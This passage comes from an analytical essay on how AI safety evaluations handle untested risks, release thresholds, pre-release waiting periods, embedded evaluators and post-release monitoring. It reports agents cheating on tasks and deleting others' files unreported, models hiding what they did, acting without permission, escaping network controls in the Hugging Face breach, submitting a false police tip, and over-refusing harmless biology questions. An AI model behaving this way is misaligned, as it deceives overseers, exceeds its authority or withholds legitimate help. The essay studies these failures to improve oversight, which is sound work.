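Coverage has since improved, at least nominally. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks for agent safety, only two of which dated from 2023. Together they touch a broad range of risks, from prompt injection to resisting shutdown. But Li and colleagues warn that counting benchmarks overstates how deeply each risk has been tested, and that robustness remains almost entirely unmeasured. They also ranked 12 models on four of the benchmarks, and agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. So even when a coverage table lists a test for a risk, another test of agent safety might rank the models differently.

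In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the EU code's four risks and found that coverage was still uneven. They tested 18 models on reworded questions and the same requests placed in simulated workplaces. When they scored each question by the model's worst response instead of its average one, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Some of this fall comes from the scoring method, because the lowest of several scores can't be above their average. A human rater also judged that 17% of the sampled changes had altered the harm in question.

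Emmerson and colleagues put the results on a public dashboard and surveyed 21 people who tried it. Twenty said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent. The survey was small and informal, but it suggests that publishing a good score without a list of gaps will mislead people.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only about a third documented their blind spots. Of the 210, 170 tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance, and two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

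More effort within a fixed list of tests doesn't help with untested categories. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) points out that attackers, whether human or automated, can't find a harm if they work within a test set that omits it. Gaikwad found that non-English prompts led a current open model to produce harms that English benchmarks missed, and proposes bringing in evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers'. An accountant, for instance, would probably have asked for more than three trials of the payment function.

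### Comparing a tested category with an untested one

With the gaps on a list, evaluators can start ranking them. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying how often a model complies with a kind of harmful request by how common such requests are in real use:

frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content and 80.6% of those involving violence or extremism. On refusals alone, violence looks like the slightly bigger problem. But requests for sexual content were about 7.5 times as common in WildChat. The formula gives about 9 failures per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 1.5 for violence. (Yu and colleagues print different results for these two categories, which do not follow from their own formula.)

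Multiplying by severity as well gives an expected harm:

expected harm = uses × failure rate × severity

Expected harm is easy to calculate for a category with test results. Suppose category A will have 900,000 uses, each failure has severity 1, and 3,000 trials without a failure have given an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. The expected harm is then at most 900. Category B will have only 1,000 uses, but each failure has severity 100, and there are no test results to bound its failure rate.

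An evaluator might use A's bound for B, multiplied by some factor *m* because B may not closely resemble A. With *m* = 10, the assumed failure rate in B is 1% and the expected harm is 1,000, slightly more than for A. The next table varies only *m*.

| Multiplier *m* | Assumed failure rate in B | Expected harm in B | Expected harm in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100 | 900 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 300 | 900 |
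| 9 | 0.9% | 900 | 900 |
| 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 900 |
| 30 | 3% | 3,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 10% | 10,000 | 900 |

B's figure ranges from one-ninth of A's to 11 times as much, and no test result has changed. If *q* is the bound from testing A, the ratio of the two harms is

(1,000 × *mq* × 100) / (900,000 × *q* × 1) = *m* / 9

and *q* has cancelled out. Ten more clean days of testing A would halve both figures and leave the ranking where it was. Two evaluators who accept the same results will disagree about which category is worse if one chooses a multiplier of 5 and the other a multiplier of 20. The figure for A also comes with 95% confidence, while the figure for B has no confidence level at all.

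Measured failure rates on similar tasks have varied by a factor of ten, so a multiplier that large is plausible. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for the published solution, compared with 3.4% in an earlier audit. The elevenfold gap has several possible causes, because the two audits probably differed in their models, their settings and how hard the auditors looked. An evaluator who borrows a rate usually can't separate such causes either. Within the newer audit, the strictest warnings against cheating cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

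### Where to spend the remaining test time

Suppose the evaluator has one day left, enough for 300 trials. Running them all on A would lower its expected harm from 900 to about 818 if every trial were clean. The same number of clean trials on B would give a bound of 1% and an expected harm of at most 1,000. The evaluator had already reached that figure by assuming a multiplier of ten, but now it would be based on evidence about B. With 334 clean trials, B's figure would fall below A's. If B fails often, the evaluator will probably find out within the day.

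If testing B directly is too slow or too dangerous, evaluators can try to measure the multiplier. For each category they have tested, they can predict the failure rate using only results from the other categories, then compare the prediction with the real result. This shows how wrong such predictions tend to be. If they are usually within a factor of three, a multiplier of 100 is hard to justify, and if they are often wrong by a factor of 50, even a multiplier of 10 is hard to justify because it may be too small.

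Comparing failure rates between tested categories only works if the model fails sometimes, because two categories with no failures give no ratio to measure. Evaluators could count minor lapses instead, which are more common, but this assumes that serious failures vary between categories in the same way. Categories also often go untested because they are unusual or hard to simulate, and both are reasons to expect larger errors there than in the tested categories.

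The severity weights influence the ranking as much as the multiplier does. If a failure in B had severity 10 instead of 100, the multiplier would have to exceed 90 before B ranked worse than A. Running more trials can't establish how bad a failure would be, and existing benchmarks offer little help. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Adding up severities also treats 100 small harms as equal to one large one, which many people would reject if the large one were irreversible.

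### How much evidence a release needs

Expected harm tells evaluators what to test next, but it doesn't tell a developer when the evidence is good enough to release. Kaur derives a threshold for this from the costs of two mistakes. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Releasing has the lower expected cost when the odds that the model is unsafe are no more than 1/*L*. If those odds were *O*<sub>0</sub> before the test, the test result has to multiply them by a factor no larger than

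τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*<sub>0</sub>)

The evidence required grows in proportion to the harm of a wrong release. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, the test has to cut those odds a hundredfold. In Kaur's calculations, which assume that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one, this takes 915 trials without a failure if the unsafe model fails once in 100 tasks, 9,204 if it fails once in 1,000, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000.

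The ten-day test falls short of the last two figures. If the system starts with even odds of being safe, and an unsafe system would have a failure rate of one in 1,000, the test's 3,000 clean trials would justify a release only if a wrong release did no more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a needless delay.

An untested category has no test result to change the odds, so the rule reduces to *O*<sub>0</sub> ≤ 1/*L*. If *L* is 100, the developer should release only if it already thinks the category has less than about a 1% chance of being unsafe. If *L* is 10, the limit is about 9%. The developer has to base this estimate on something other than tests of the category, such as results in similar categories or the record of an earlier model.

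The rule gives a decision for any set of losses, but it doesn't specify whose losses to count. Most of the loss from a delay falls on the developer, although customers lose something too. Much of the harm from a wrong release may fall on people who never bought the product. A developer that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low.

*L* also depends on what the developer could do instead. Blocking category B loses 901,000 uses if the developer has to hold back the whole model, but only 1,000 if it can switch B off and release the rest. The harm from wrongly allowing B is the same in both cases, so *L* is much higher in the second, and the developer should ask for much more evidence before allowing B.

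### Treating the untested as dangerous

When evidence is missing, some developers take precautions as if the risk were present. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use in making weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but added them because it could not rule that out. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

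Both companies had run tests and found the results inconclusive. The argument for precaution is at least as strong where nobody has run any. Precaution doesn't require anyone to guess a multiplier, and it gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, since only evidence can lift the restrictions. Kaur's rule also leads to precaution when *L* is very high.

Precaution requires a named danger and a safeguard that fits it. OpenAI and Anthropic could apply filters for biological weapons because they had already built them. No comparable safeguard would have stopped GPT-4o from telling users that bad plans were brilliant. Precaution also hinders legitimate users, such as the researchers whose harmless biology questions GPT-5.5 refused. If a developer treated every untested category as dangerous, a general assistant would have hardly any uses left. Precaution works best for a short list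 of catastrophic risks.

### Starting from the previous model's record

A new model usually has a predecessor that millions of people have used for months, including for tasks no tester thought of. If the older model rarely caused trouble in some category, that is a reason to expect the same of the new one. In the GPT-5.4 study, using the old model's failure rates as forecasts for the new one worked about as well as simulation.

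A test published in December 2026 shows the risk of relying too heavily on one model's results to predict another's, even when the same company made both. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, averaging over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, nearly eight times as often.

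The two Gemini models have different names and may be meant for different jobs, so this is not a clean comparison of a model with its successor. A model's developer does seem to be some guide to how much it cheats, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But closely related models can differ in other ways. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and Sol below that level.

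An older model's record is most useful when the new model is a modest update and people will keep using it in much the same way. The record provides no evidence about abilities the older model lacked.

### Allowing only tested uses

Makers of self-driving cars let them drive themselves only under certain conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. The domain might be motorways in daylight and dry weather, and the car has to hand over to a driver or stop safely when those conditions end. Under ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, manufacturers should also search for unknown hazardous situations until the remaining risk is acceptable. Restricting use makes this search much smaller but doesn't remove the need for it.

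In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhiyin Zhou (2026) recommends something similar for language models built into products such as medical software. An assistant in a clinical research system may be meant only to answer questions about settings and documentation, but a user will eventually ask it for a diagnosis. Zhou says the assistant should refuse or redirect such requests, and testers should check whether it does. This turns an open-ended set of untested tasks into one category, "requests outside the permitted uses", which testers can sample.

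The comparison with cars is imperfect. A car can measure rain and its own speed, but an assistant has to work out from a user's words whether a request is within its limits, and users can get past refusals by rewording their requests. An agent may also start on a permitted task and find that the obvious next step is forbidden. And restricting a general assistant would remove much of what customers pay for.

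Restrictions are much more reliable when ordinary software enforces them. An agent with no access to the payment system can't make payments through it, however the request is worded. If the developer of the office agent withheld payments and login changes, customers would lose 2% of its uses, and the severity-weighted total would fall by about a third. Some risk would remain, because the agent could still write a script for a person to run. This is probably the best of the approaches for a single product with separable functions, but it is hard to see where the boundary would go for a chatbot that people use for everything.

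### The objection that categories are endless

One objection to marking the gaps on a list of categories is that any such list is arbitrary and incomplete, so the marks give false comfort. The EU's code of practice deals with this partly by fixing a minimum. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, every provider that follows the code has to assess four named risks and look for others by considering what the model can do and how people are likely to use it. This prevents a developer from leaving out an awkward subject that is on the fixed list, and at least makes someone responsible for looking beyond it.

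The shares of use of all task categories add up to 100%, however many categories there are. A thousand obscure categories that each receive 0.001% of use make up 1% of the total, and most can stay untested without much consequence unless a failure would be very severe. Evaluators can also add a row called "other" for the remaining tasks. If 3% of a random sample of real conversations fit none of the named categories, that row accounts for roughly 3% of use, and evaluators can replay those conversations with the new model. Good–Turing estimation can help them judge how many kinds of failure remain unseen there.

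Like any replay of old conversations, this misses the uses people will invent for a more capable model, and nobody can say how severe a failure in those uses would be. Bengio and colleagues add, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that some problems, such as an agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. The objection is therefore right that the list will miss things, but that doesn't justify a developer skipping the payments row.

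### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had dropped the release and would work on the safety of later models instead.

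The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar." She told Zeff that it had become worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

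OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra for both kinds of behaviour, as it had GPT-6 Astra. Without those tests, it would have had to rely on the earlier model's record, which would have made GPT-6.1 Astra look safer than it was. The bad results also made it simpler to decide against release than it would have been to decide in favour. OpenAI did not need to know how the model behaved in the untested categories, because good behaviour there would not have made up for dishonesty in ordinary work.

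The tests may not have been the only reason. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. In Kaur's terms, these events probably led OpenAI to expect more harm from a wrong release, so results that might have been acceptable in the spring no longer were. The downside of caution turned out to be modest, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new model.

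## What longer testing, earlier access and monitoring after release add

A developer could use a delay like the one that followed GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation, or a longer one, to do more testing. Most of the doubt about a well-tested model concerns tasks outside the test, so how much the evidence would improve depends on what the testers do with the time.

### Longer tests

If evaluators use extra days to run more of the same tests, they need twice as many failure-free trials to halve the 3/*n* bound. Extending the ten-day test to 90 days would lower the bound from 0.1% to about 0.011%, but only for tasks in the pool.

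Longer testing helps more when the tasks are long. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures, assuming the evaluator either marks 300 short trials a day or keeps 20 long jobs running at once.

| Length of test | Short tasks | Five-day jobs | Three-week jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1% | 7% | no job finishes |
| 30 days | 0.03% | 2.5% | 14% |
| 90 days | 0.011% | 0.8% | 4% |

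Ten days of testing can't show how an agent behaves in the third week of a job, however many copies the evaluator runs. Some problems may take that long to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists swarms of agents, very long tasks and memory as areas where more capable models have problems that short tests rarely reveal.

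Evaluators can also spend the extra time on categories they had left out. A 90-day test is 80 days longer than a ten-day test, which would allow 300 trials in each of 80 new categories. If those trials produced no failures, each category would have an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate, where before it had none. This is the best use of a longer test because evaluators would measure the new categories instead of assuming that results from other categories carry over to them.

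Somebody still has to write those tests and decide what counts as a failure in each. METR ran out of hard tasks for Mythos 5, so more days with the model would not have helped without more tasks. Charnock and colleagues estimate that evaluators need more than three weeks before they can start designing new methods. If they are right, extending testing from one week to five would add much more than extending it from five to nine.

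The 20 business days (about four weeks) in the EU code are long enough to be useful by that standard, but they are a guide to what is usually adequate, not a fixed minimum for every test.

### Waiting periods

Testers get more time only if the developer holds the model back, and annawang proposes a law requiring this. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing, even internally, for a waiting period that would start at ten days and might rise to 90. The wait would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete it. An auditor could shorten it in an emergency, for example if the developer needed a new model to counter one already causing damage.

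The fingerprint is a hash of the model's weights, and changing a single weight changes it, so a company could not test one version and use another. The company could keep training during the wait, but the newer version would need its own wait before anyone used it. annawang also considered blocking further training but decided against it, partly because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

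Anthropic has adopted a narrower wait, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it.

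Amodei wants to slow the process by which AI models help to build their successors, and the commitment serves that purpose better than it serves testing. As worded, it lets Anthropic use the new model for other internal work from the first day and does not require anyone to test the model during the 14 days. If evaluators had the model for all 14 days, they could run 4,200 short trials at the usual rate, for a bound of about 0.07%.

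Most of the public argument has been about how much the wait would slow AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only 37 days, because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects the wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up throughout. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate and calculates that even six 14-day waits, one for each generation of models, would add up to only 84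 days.

Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage when it has close competitors. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls that delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies therefore seem unlikely to adopt a 90-day wait for every new model voluntarily, which is a good reason to require one by law if it is worth having.

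### The breach of Hugging Face

Longer testing at the end of development does not prevent failures that happen earlier. In July 2026, during routine internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and that the break-in was an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a model that OpenAI used only for internal research was responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, the week after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

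Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Testing only the model doesn't check those procedures, including whether the company monitors every place where the model runs.

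In January 2025, 18 months before the breach, METR made much the same case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It pointed out that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys. A powerful AI system can endanger the public while still in the laboratory, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals of its own. METR considers pre-release tests necessary but wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before staff start using a model widely.

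Apollo is clearly right about the timing. The research model was for internal use only, so it might never have reached the stage at which outsiders normally test. But earlier outside testing would not necessarily have prevented the breach. The models broke out during a test, and OpenAI's own staff, who had more access than any outsider, did not stop them in time. An outside group running the same exercise a month earlier could have caused the same incident.

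The better argument for having outsiders there is that someone whose only job was to look for warning signs might have raised the alarm. OpenAI's report describes agents using a piece of internal software in unexpected ways in May and compromising it in early July, which led to an outage. Nobody can check whether an outsider would have raised the alarm, and Apollo, which does this kind of work, has an interest in the conclusion.

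Deeper access also helps evaluators choose what to test, including tasks they might otherwise miss. An evaluator who had seen the poisoned fish recipes in Dubiński and colleagues' training data would probably have thought of asking about fishing. Apollo Research (2026) also wants external evaluators to have white-box access because models may recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). Looking inside a model might reveal this even if its written reasoning doesn't show it, although no method does so reliably yet.

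### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and likens them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

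*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms of the agreements OpenAI signed with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can take samples from checkpoints during the run and read records of the model's attempts. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

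Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. The team wants to know whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Of these, only trying to provoke subversion in tests resembles ordinary pre-release testing.

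Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

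It also seems to fall short of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Under the letter's conditions, redactions would be temporary and made only to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and security. Evaluators would also have the same access as highly privileged employees, and funding they could count on even after an unflattering report. Chan's worry that testers have to keep a company's goodwill applies at least as much to evaluators working in its offices as to people sending prompts from outside.

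The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is the main objection to these measures. An evaluator could work in the developer's offices with the entire training set and still learn nothing about how a model will treat customers. Access provides evidence only if evaluators use it to run a check that could reveal a problem.

Apollo's question about internal use is a good candidate. Suppose its team went through 100,000 internal runs with a monitor that catches half of all real attempts at subversion, and found none. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such attempts would be

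3 / (100,000 × 0.5) = 0.006%

The runs would be real work that no tester had chosen, which is a big advantage over a benchmark. However, the calculation needs the figure of one half, which someone has to measure by planting known cases and counting how many the monitor finds. Without that figure, there is no bound, however good the access. METR's planned work on OpenAI's monitors may help with this measurement. OpenAI's staff also give the models different work than most customers do, so one would still have to assume that the results apply to customers' tasks.

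Apollo itself warns, in its principles for this kind of work, that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The open letter's signatories likewise treat the work as a complement to wider outside research.

### Gradual release

Even an evaluator with full access can't observe uses that people will invent only after they have the model. Software companies have long handled this problem by giving a new version to a small share of users and watching what happens before releasing it to everyone else. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, explains this practice. Test environments are never identical to the live system, and some defects appear only under real traffic.

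Even a limited release produces far more data than pre-release testing. The imaginary office agent had three test runs on payments and none on changing who can log in. If it will eventually handle ten million jobs a day and its developer starts with a random 1% of them, the agent will make about 1,900 payments and 100 login changes on the first day. If none goes wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate falls from 63% to 0.16% for payments, and login changes get a bound of about 3%. These jobs also come from real customers, so nobody needs to argue that the test resembles real use.

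The drawback of a gradual release is that the failures are real too. If the agent gets one payment in 200 wrong, nine or ten payments will go wrong on the first day, compared with about 950 in a full release. A gradual release is probably the best test available for harms that are fairly common, appear quickly and can be put right.

Releasing a model to a small share of traffic first is a poor test for catastrophes. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe once in every billion uses on average, and ten days at 1% of traffic comes to a million uses. There is a 99.9% chance that nothing will happen in those ten days and the developer will go ahead. At full traffic, the first catastrophe then happens after 100 days on average, and the monitoring system records no sign of it beforehand. Monitoring can help prevent severe failures only where warning signs occur more often than the failures themselves,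 as they did in the Hugging Face breach, and where someone responds to them.

Some frequent harms are still hard to catch in a gradual release. A user may take months to become dependent on a chatbot, and by then the chatbot is available to everyone. People who volunteer for early access may also use a model differently from other users. The developer also has to measure the right thing. For example, OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o on a small group of users before the full release, and they liked it.

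Withdrawing a model stops further harm through the company's own service but does not recover a lost payment or a leaked file. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw it. Gradual release therefore suits hosted chatbots much better than open-weight models.

### Watching after release

In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue for auditing AI systems for as long as they are in use, because users change their behaviour in response to a system and find uses its makers never intended. They treat auditing as the statistical problem of continually estimating the risk that a system is breaking a stated constraint. They warn that an average over all uses can be misleading, since the same model may be used by a teacher planning lessons and by a programmer. An auditor would have to track each category of use separately,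 as with the payments row in the office agent's table.

The constraint has to be clear before the data come in. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the tool was fair by a different standard, under which a given score should mean the same thing for every group. More data could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as a failure. Safety tests are even more open to this kind of dispute, because "behaves safely" can be interpreted in far more ways than "treats groups equally".

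Problems are also harder to fix once a model is in use. Developers have to act quickly, and Vadlamani and colleagues say this rules out retraining the whole model. OpenAI was able to undo its GPT-4o update by restoring the earlier version, but a developer may not have that option if its new model has created a new line of business.

Evaluators can also use monitoring to learn when an old test result no longer applies, for example because a chatbot tested without web search can now search the web. UK AISI suggests testing again after significant changes to a released system, such as a new tool, a longer context window or an option for customers to fine-tune it, and after outside advances that let people get more out of the same model.

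All of this depends on noticing failures promptly, which is hard even for a company monitoring its own work. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

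One of these actions was a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Safety tests probably had no category for sending tips to the police.

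The longer a developer takes to notice a failure, the more damage it does. If a model with ten million uses a day fails once in 100,000 uses, it fails 100 times a day. A developer who notices within a day can limit the total to about 100 failures, while one who takes two months will have about 6,000. Slow monitoring may be adequate inside a company, where the model does relatively little work, but inadequate for a public product.

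Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is sensible, because a test should not take up police time, but making tests safer in this way can leave more tasks untested. Anthropic will learn less from its tests about how Claude behaves on the real web, and will have to rely more on simulated websites, which a model may recognise as simulations.

### What the law requires

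American state laws mostly deal with disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

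Neither law requires an AI system to pass a particular test before release, so neither treats a pass as proof of safety. Their reporting rules should help outsiders learn about failures that no test had covered. But the reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they do little to speed up detection. A false police tip that ends up in spam would also probably be too minor to count as critical.

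Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would go further. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Approval would not guarantee that a model is safe, though people might well assume it did. A rule that applied only at release would also not have covered the research model behind much of the Hugging Face breach.

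*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation meant to close that gap, including risk assessments, mandatory testing and evaluators inside every frontier company. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. Lifland supports this power but doubts that the government can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature.

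Treating a passed test as proof of safety would matter most in deciding liability. If a court accepted regulatory approval as a complete defence, a company would have little reason to look for failures outside the approved tests. Amodei opposes such a defence, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under Amodei's approach, companies would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with every AI law. A developer that had tested the office agent's payments only three times could not defend itself simply by pointing to 3,000 clean trials.
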